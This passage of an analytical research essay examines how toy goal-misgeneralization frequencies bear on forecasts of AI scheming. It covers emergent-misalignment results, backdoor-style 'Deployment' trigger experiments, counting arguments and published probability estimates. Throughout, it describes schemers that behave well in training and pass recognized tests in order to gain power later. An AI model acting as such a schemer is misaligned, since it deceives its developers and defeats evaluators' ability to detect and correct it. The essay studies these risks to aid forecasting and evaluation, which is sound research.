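In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to varying α in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually call for running code. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as an instruction to put the final answer between tags. They then gave the model new mathematics questions with and without the cue, and measured how much the cue increased its use of web search. They also varied how reliably the cue accompanied questions that called for a search.

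| Cue-bearing training questions paired with search | Increase in searches, harder mathematics | Increase in searches, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The effect nearly vanishes between 80 and 70 per cent. But Yang and colleagues trained only one seed per setting, so the sharp drop could be a difference between two particular runs. The rates are also measured over episodes, so they don't show how many runs would learn the shortcut.

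The shortcut has to fail more often here than in the gridworlds before the model drops it, but the shares aren't directly comparable. They cover only questions with the cue, and an unnecessary search doesn't reduce the model's reward if its final answer is still right, so such questions barely distinguish the shortcut from the intended behavior. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for every search or piece of code that a second language model judged unnecessary, the cue no longer had any real effect.

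The cue's meaning also mattered. A label that looked like a web index entry increased searches on school mathematics questions by 39.2 points. When the researchers instead marked the factual questions with cues that suggested programming, such as a code notebook header, searches rose by at most 3.5 points. This supports the objection about pretrained concepts, because a cue's prior meaning can change how readily a model adopts it. In the main experiments, the model formed a shortcut for web search, which it had learned to use well. It made little progress on the mathematics questions and formed no comparable shortcut for running code.

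Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training can determine which of two goals a model learns from data that fit both. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1-8B on chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences were consistent with a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value. Before this fine-tuning, they trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and another on documents that explained them by American values.

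After identical fine-tuning on the cheese chats, the first model preferred cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Li and colleagues averaged the results over four seeds. Documents alone had a weaker effect than documents followed by the cheese chats, so the ambiguous data contributed. But a prediction based only on the cheese data and α would have been the same for both models, and therefore wrong about at least one.

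### Seeds and emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the training data also fit more than one description. A model trained on insecure code might learn only to write such code, or it might become harmful more generally. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with models fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither.

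The three mixed cases may exaggerate how much the seed matters. The gap in alignment score for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Both gaps were in the same direction, but only the second was statistically significant. The same seed gave the larger gap in all five affected models. This could be chance, since if the runs were independent, one of the two seeds would give the larger gap in all five about 6 per cent of the time. But the runs would not be independent if the seed fixed something that the models shared, such as the order of the examples.

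Model size and training length also mattered. Only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds. In the affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Taylor and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to exploit flaws in a reward can cause broader misalignment, although the effect was weak or absent in two Qwen3 models.

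Pooling such results would be difficult. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measured rates depend on the test questions, the language model that judges the answers and the cut-offs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A hierarchical model of these experiments would need an effect for each study as well as each language model, and two seeds per language model would be too few to estimate run-level frequencies precisely.

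### From a toy frequency to a language model

No published study appears to have predicted how often a language model learns proxy goals from the frequency measured in a gridworld. The closest attempts predict one language model's behavior from another's. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation, and measured how 23 other traits changed. The changes in two of the models predicted those in the third with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which had seen the test definitions but none of the results, reached only about 0.35.

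Hunter and colleagues did each training run only once, so variation between seeds may explain some of the forecasts' errors. Still, forecasts based on results from similar systems predicted the changes much better than forecasts reasoned from a description. Gridworlds are much less similar to language models than language models are to each other, so a forecast based on gridworlds should have to be more accurate than one based on other language models before anyone relies on it.

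The option-A experiment would suit a first test. A researcher could move the correct answer away from A in a share α of the training questions. Always choosing A would earn an average reward of 1 − α, while a model that solves 67 per cent of the problems would earn 0.67. Choosing A therefore earns more until α reaches 0.33. The model could do better by solving the easy questions and choosing A for the rest, so 0.33 is only a rough guide.

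At α = 0.15, the two ways of forecasting give different results. Based on the gridworld thresholds of 1 to 10 per cent, perhaps 10 per cent of runs would learn to choose A. Based on the comparison of rewards, perhaps 80 per cent would. To test the forecasts, the researcher could fix a cut-off for classifying runs and train 20 copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B with different seeds. If 15 of them learned to choose A, the gridworld forecast would have a Brier score of 0.61 and the reward-based forecast a score of 0.19.

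## Using the frequencies in a forecast of scheming

A language model can have a proxy goal without scheming, so even an exact prediction of how often training produces proxy goals would not give the probability of scheming. To use that prediction, a forecaster needs to know the steps between having a proxy goal and scheming, and what can be learned about each step from frequencies in toy environments.

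### What the forecast is about

A usable forecast specifies an event, a class of systems, a date and a way of judging the outcome. In his 25 per cent estimate, Carlsmith counts a model as scheming if it performs well in training in substantial part to gain power. The estimate covers models that are trained to predict data and then trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, long-running, real-world tasks. He also assumes that AI development still resembles that of 2023, and that nobody has strong tools for reading a model's motives from its internals.

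Other researchers use "scheming" more broadly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, defines it as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. A model that secretly breaks a rule to finish a task could count under this definition even if it isn't seeking power. Measurements of how often current models act covertly therefore aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25 per cent.

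Forecasters often refer to the first systems that reach some level of capability instead of giving a date, so anyone who needs a date also needs a separate forecast of when those systems will arrive. The chance that at least one system schemes also depends on how many systems there are. If ten models each have an independent 25 per cent chance of scheming, the chance that at least one does is about 94 per cent, but if the same causes would make all of them scheme or none, that chance is only 25 per cent.

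The outcome is hard to judge because a schemer behaves well on any test that it recognizes. Carlsmith suggests traps, which are fake opportunities to escape or seize control, and honest tests, which don't depend on fooling the model. One honest test would give a model so much freedom and so many resources in a secure environment that openly pursuing its goal there beats waiting for power. Suppose evaluators would identify a schemer 40 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse 2 per cent of other models. A 25 per cent forecast of scheming then implies only an 11.5 per cent forecast that the evaluators will report it:

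0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.115.

The developer's response also affects what evaluators find. *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be* argues that developers who caught a model scheming would quickly stop it, for instance by halting deployment or training against the behaviour. Scheming would therefore first arise roughly when models are capable enough to get away with it. Forecasters should state whether their forecast covers models still in development or only those that remain after the developer has dealt with any scheming it caught.

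### The steps to scheming

Write A for awareness of being in training, B for having a beyond-episode goal, and J for the judgement that performing well now will serve that goal by gaining power. The probability of scheming is

P(scheming) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(J | A and B),

where the bar means "given". Carlsmith's 25 per cent assumes A, so it covers only the last two factors. He gives no separate numbers for them. He expects awareness by default in systems that do real-world tasks while interacting with the internet, and is much less sure about the other two steps.

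The frequency of proxy goals in toy environments can inform only part of P(B | A), because a model could have an unintended goal that ends with the episode. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of an unintended goal, a 60 per cent chance that such a goal reaches beyond the episode, and a 52 per cent chance of then judging that scheming would serve the goal. These invented numbers multiply to 25 per cent. If toy experiments led a forecaster to raise the first number to 90 per cent, the product would rise only to 28 per cent. If they led the forecaster to lower it to 40 per cent, the product would halve. A forecaster who already expects unintended goals would therefore change the forecast more on finding that proxies are rare than on finding that they are common.

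It also matters whether a model acquires a beyond-episode goal before or after it becomes aware of its training. Carlsmith describes three routes to such a goal. In the first two, the goal arises because pursuing it happens to earn reward, either before the model is aware or afterwards. In the third, a model that is already aware acquires the goal because scheming raises its reward. Toy agents are unaware of their training, so their frequencies bear mainly on the first route. Carlsmith doesn't rule out the third route, but he has doubts about it because training changes a model in tiny steps that each have to improve reward, and a partly built schemer may not score any better.

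The same frequency of proxy goals could be much more serious in a capable system than in a maze. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the game of keys and chests as an example of goal misgeneralization and argue that more capable systems could learn misaligned goals of much broader scope. They imagine an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which outcomes bring reward. If the model of reward is biased, improving the model of the world makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing. Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how far existing agents plan towards goals that they represent internally.

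### Why fewer proxies need not mean fewer schemers

Carlsmith distinguishes four main types of model that training might produce. The table shows how each would behave in Cheese on a Dish if it could understand its own training.

| Type of model | What it wants | In a distinguishing level during training | When it can safely do as it likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training saint | cheese, as training intends | goes to the cheese | goes to the cheese |
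| Misgeneralized model that doesn't game training | the dish | goes to the dish and loses reward | goes to the dish |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | the reward itself | goes to the cheese | does whatever it expects to earn reward |
| Schemer | for example, as many dishes as possible in the long run | goes to the cheese | pursues dishes, or the power to get more of them |

Real models could mix these motives. The gridworld agents that researchers count as pursuing a proxy correspond to the misgeneralized model. Of the four models, only this one loses reward in a distinguishing level. Raising α penalizes it and leaves the schemer's reward unchanged.

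A falling dose-response curve is compatible with more scheming. In an invented example, 100 runs at a low α produce 60 misgeneralized models, 35 saints and 5 schemers. The researcher then raises α until no misgeneralized models remain, and saints and schemers replace them in the same ratio of seven to one. The proxy count falls from 60 to 0, but the expected number of schemers rises from 5 to 12.5.

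In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) begins his case for expecting scheming with this problem. He grants that developers can fix the CoinRun agent "by just moving the gold coin". He then imagines enough adversarial training (training on situations chosen to expose the model's mistakes) that a model has to understand fully what training rewards. A schemer, which he calls a deceptively aligned model, can understand this as well as an aligned model and behave identically.

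In the choice between a saint and a schemer, α is therefore effectively zero in every level. The most relevant toy results are those at α = 0, where inductive bias and the seed determine which goal an agent learns. But the biases researchers found there involved things like colour channels and the number of grids for a dish. They don't indicate whether training would favour a schemer over a saint, so the α = 0 frequencies can't be applied directly to that choice.

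A schemer's goal may begin as an ordinary proxy, so toy results still seem to inform the first step when the goal arises before the model is aware of its training. As Carlsmith points out, training at that stage penalizes even a beyond-episode goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. More levels that distinguish proxies from the intended goal could then remove proxies that would otherwise motivate scheming later.

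How late in training a proxy disappears then matters more than whether it is there at the end. In the version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls, the agent went through a proxy phase even though α was about two thirds. If a more capable model became aware of its training during such a phase, it might start fetching the cheese to protect its long-term interest in the corner. A researcher who tested only the final model would record a success. Reporting how long the proxy lasts in each run would be better for a forecast.

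Hubinger expects awareness to come before the proxies are perfect, because correcting a nearly right proxy brings little extra reward, while understanding the world better may bring much more. Toy experiments could measure how quickly the gains from correcting a proxy diminish, but not when awareness would arrive.

### What a game would need to reach the later steps

To test for beyond-episode goals, Carlsmith suggests using agents capable enough to weigh some coins now against more coins later. In a maze, for example, leaving the cheese uneaten could double the cheese in the next maze, while training rewards each maze separately. An agent that leaves the cheese gives up reward in this episode for a gain in the next. The share of runs that produce such an agent would be an estimate of how often goals reach beyond the episode, at least in that game.

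The researcher would have to check that training didn't reward this patience. Carlsmith cites work by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which very simple agents learned to optimize across episodes, even though their training method was supposed to be short-sighted. An episode in Carlsmith's sense may therefore last longer than one maze.

To study awareness, the game would have to give agents information about their own training. A researcher could add a lamp that is lit only during training. But if an agent fetches the cheese when the lamp is lit and the dish when it isn't, this doesn't establish scheming, because training never constrained what the agent does with the lamp off. The agent may have learned one habit for each state of the lamp.

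A better test would be to tell the agent that training now rewards something else. Hubinger expects a deceptively aligned model to act on this information without further training, because it wants to do whatever scores well. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would do the same. To tell the two apart, the researcher could convince the agent that the episode is its last and that its performance won't affect any later system. Only the reward seeker would then still have a reason to perform well.

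The game would also have to make good performance useful for the agent's later aims. In the usual story, a schemer performs well so that training won't change its goal. Carlsmith doubts this would always work. Training keeps adjusting a model after it starts to scheme, and since many other long-term goals would lead to the same behaviour, its goal could drift without losing reward. The goal also has to last until the schemer, or a later system that shares the goal, has a good enough chance of gaining power.

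Researchers can test parts of this in language models. Carlsmith describes a proposal by Hubinger and colleagues (2023) to train a model to give hostile answers when a prompt carries the label "Deployment" but not when it carries the label "Training". Researchers would then reward the model for being helpful and harmless in further training, and check whether the hostility survived. Repeating this with many seeds would measure how often a planted behaviour persists, but not how often such behaviour arises without being planted.

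These later tests need an agent that can understand statements about its own training, which probably means a language model. Training one from scratch takes far more than the 40 minutes of GPU time that a small maze agent needs, and fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model doesn't show how results vary between pretraining runs. Researchers therefore probably can't do thousands of full training runs with agents that might be capable of scheming.

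### Which model would training select?

Without direct measurements, forecasters rely on arguments about inductive bias. In one of the two cases Hubinger considers, training is highly path dependent, meaning that the outcome depends on which changes to the model come first and how much reward each one brings. Once a model understands its training, replacing its imperfect proxies with the rewarded goal requires specifying that goal precisely, and each error reduces reward. Turning the proxies into long-term goals doesn't require this precision, because a model with the long-term goal of collecting gold coins has a reason to use everything it knows about training to score well now. Hubinger thinks this second change is smaller and improves performance faster.

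If path dependence is low, Hubinger expects training to find roughly the same simple solution every time. An aligned model has to store either the whole training objective or a reliable way to find it. A deceptively aligned model can store any simple long-term goal and work out what training rewards as it runs. This takes extra computation, which would be a disadvantage if training favoured fast algorithms. But he thinks a strong preference for speed would make models generalize badly, so competitive developers wouldn't want it. He concludes that training favours deception by default whether path dependence is high or low.

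He is unsure how large a disadvantage non-deceptive models have, and he measures it in bits, where each bit halves their odds. He thinks developers might fairly easily overcome a disadvantage of ten bits, or odds of about 1 to 1,000, but 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. Counting runs could measure only small disadvantages. If 500 runs produced no aligned model, the one-sided upper bound on the frequency of aligned models would be 0.6 per cent, and we could conclude only that the disadvantage is at least about seven bits.

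Carlsmith thinks the advantage schemers get from having simpler goals is probably small. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 per cent of its capacity to representing at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a millionth of its capacity. Any capable model also has to understand what training rewards, so an aligned model can use a concept that a schemer would need anyway. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it.

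Carlsmith gives more weight to a counting argument. Many long-term goals could motivate scheming, while a non-scheming model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. In the strict version, training probably selects a schemer because more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers. Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, since training might favour one type of model over another. Similarly, if we don't know what food Bob likes, knowing that his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one doesn't tell us which kind he will choose. Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy version. In this version, scheming deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, unless there is some reason to think training avoids them all.

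Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They object mainly that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though an astronomical number of functions answer those 992 correctly and nearly all the others wrongly.

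Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data. These networks had nearly the same weights as networks that generalize well, but ordinary training did not produce them. Counting possible outcomes therefore gives no probability unless there is reason to treat the outcomes as equally likely. Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI system has a separate goal that training picks from a long list. They see a goal as a way of summarizing patterns of behaviour. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

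One commenter on their essay uses CoinRun as evidence. When a small share of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent could have learned any of countless strange rules that fit those levels, but it learned to seek coins. Another commenter replies that a sensible counting argument gives simpler possibilities more weight, so it doesn't predict that networks fail to generalize. He adds that a schemer with almost any goal would give the right answers in training, but that scheming is far beyond a CoinRun agent's abilities. The CoinRun result is good evidence against treating all functions as equally likely, but the reply seems right that it is weak evidence about scheming.

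Belrose and Pope's example defeats the strict counting argument, but it doesn't justify their figure of 0.1 per cent, because a bad argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. To justify the figure, they need reasons to think training disfavours schemers, and they give these only briefly. One is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming needs. This reason is weaker for models that reason in writing, since they don't have to fit the whole chain into a single pass through the network. Another is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Belrose and Pope also write that deep learning is strongly biased towards "networks that generalize the way humans want", but the CoinRun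 agents trained with a fixed coin are a counterexample.

*counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, describes counting arguments as holding only "absent any strong reason" to expect the less numerous outcome. A measured frequency could supply such a reason, but only if it compared schemers with aligned models. The gridworld frequencies instead compare misgeneralized agents with aligned ones.

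### Published estimates

| Source | Estimate | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | about 25% | goal-directed, aware of training, somewhat better than human, standard training |
| Greenblatt | about 25% | first AI systems able to make top human experts obsolete |
| *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* | about 15% | first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold |
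| Wheaton | under 1% | transformative AI trained by default methods |
| Belrose and Pope | perhaps 0.1% or less | future AI systems in which scheming would have to emerge spontaneously |

In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates how likely scheming is and considers how far key evidence is likely to move his estimate. He and his co-authors had already published evidence for some components of scheming in language models. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes such a change, from the roughly 25 per cent that its author might have guessed in 2022 to about 15 per cent. One reason is that rewarding unintended behaviour would produce schemers only if the behaviour were of a kind that strongly favours them. The same objection applies to treating a high frequency of proxy goals as evidence of scheming.

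Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* lists four properties that a model needs for deceptive alignment, starting with goal-directed behaviour, which Carlsmith's 25 per cent estimate assumes. A forecaster who accepted that estimate but gave only even odds of a goal-directed, aware model would put the overall probability at 12.5 per cent. Some of the gap between the published estimates may therefore come from their different assumptions.

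The measured frequencies probably don't explain most of the difference between a 25 per cent estimate of scheming and a 0.1 per cent estimate. The corresponding odds, 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, differ by a factor of 333. A result that is twice as likely if scheming will occur as if it won't would raise an estimate of 0.1 per cent only to about 0.2 per cent. Raising it to 25 per cent would take at least nine such results, all independent.

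### A worked update

As an illustration with hypothetical numbers, a forecaster might start with a 25 per cent probability of scheming, or odds of 1 to 3. An experiment then produces a result that is twice as likely if scheming will occur as if it will not. By Bayes' theorem, the odds double to 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40 per cent.

This assumes that the experiment bears on advanced AI systems at all. Suppose there is only a 0.2 probability that it does. If it does, the result has a probability of 0.6 if scheming is coming and 0.3 if it isn't. If the experiment is irrelevant, the result has a probability of 0.45 either way. Overall,

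P(result | scheming) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.48

P(result | no scheming) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.42.

The result is now only 1.14 times as likely if scheming will occur as if it won't. This raises the odds of scheming from 0.333 to 0.381, and the probability from 25 to about 28 per cent.

| Probability that the experiment is relevant | Forecast if the result occurs | Forecast if it doesn't |
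|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 16% |

The forecasts in each row average to 25 per cent when weighted by how likely each outcome is. A forecaster who expects an experiment to raise the estimate on average should therefore raise it before the experiment.

More training runs can make the toy frequency more precise without making the experiment more relevant. For example, an experiment might be a perfect test if it is relevant, always giving a positive result when scheming is coming and never when it isn't. If it is irrelevant, it gives a positive result half the time. With a 0.2 probability that the experiment is relevant, a positive result would raise the forecast only from 25 to 33 per cent. Testing whether toy frequencies predict the behaviour of language models could therefore help a forecaster more than training another thousand maze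 agents.

The likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3 are the probabilities that researchers would observe a given frequency of proxy learning in a world where advanced systems scheme and in a world where they don't. Neither is a frequency over seeds, so if 60 per cent of agents learn a proxy, a forecaster can't enter 0.6 into the formula. Gridworld experiments don't measure these two probabilities. For most existing proxy experiments they may be nearly equal, since simple agents could learn to run right in either world.

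### What a frequency means for a single run

A frontier model usually comes from one full training run, whereas a run-level frequency describes many. If 30 per cent of comparable runs produced a schemer and nothing distinguished the new run from the others, 30 per cent would be a reasonable forecast for it, although the resulting model would either be a schemer or not.

A 25 per cent forecast of scheming can mean that one in four training runs produces a schemer, depending on the seed. It can also mean that the training method produces schemers either always or never, and the forecaster is 25 per cent confident that it always does. These cases correspond roughly to the high and low path dependence that Hubinger describes. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites copies of BERT that were fine-tuned on the same data but sometimes generalized very differently. For low path dependence,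 he cites some networks trained on arithmetic that eventually settled on the exact solution whatever they had done earlier. He leans slightly towards low path dependence.

The distinction affects how much a forecaster can learn about the next model from the first. Suppose the forecaster considers the two situations equally likely, and evaluators establish that the first model isn't a schemer. If the method always gives the same result, the next model won't be a schemer either. If the seed decides, the next model still has a 25 per cent chance of being one. The forecast for the next model falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent. If the first model had been a schemer, the forecast would have risen to 62.5 per cent. Retraining with a new seed could also get rid of a schemer, but only if the seed decides the result.

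Toy experiments can help here by showing how much the learned goal varies between seeds. The seed mattered a great deal for maze agents trained on a red line, some of which learned to pursue its colour and others its shape. It mattered much less for CoinRun agents trained with the coin in a fixed position. The seed's effect evidently depends on the task, and no toy result shows which case scheming would resemble.

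A released model also isn't a random draw from all possible runs, because a developer may fine-tune several copies of a model and release one that passes its behavioural tests. Those tests can remove misgeneralized models, but a schemer tries to pass them. In the earlier example with 60 misgeneralized models, 35 saints and 5 schemers, tests that removed all the misgeneralized models and no others would leave 40 candidates. A randomly chosen candidate would then have a one in eight chance of being a schemer, up from one in twenty before the tests.
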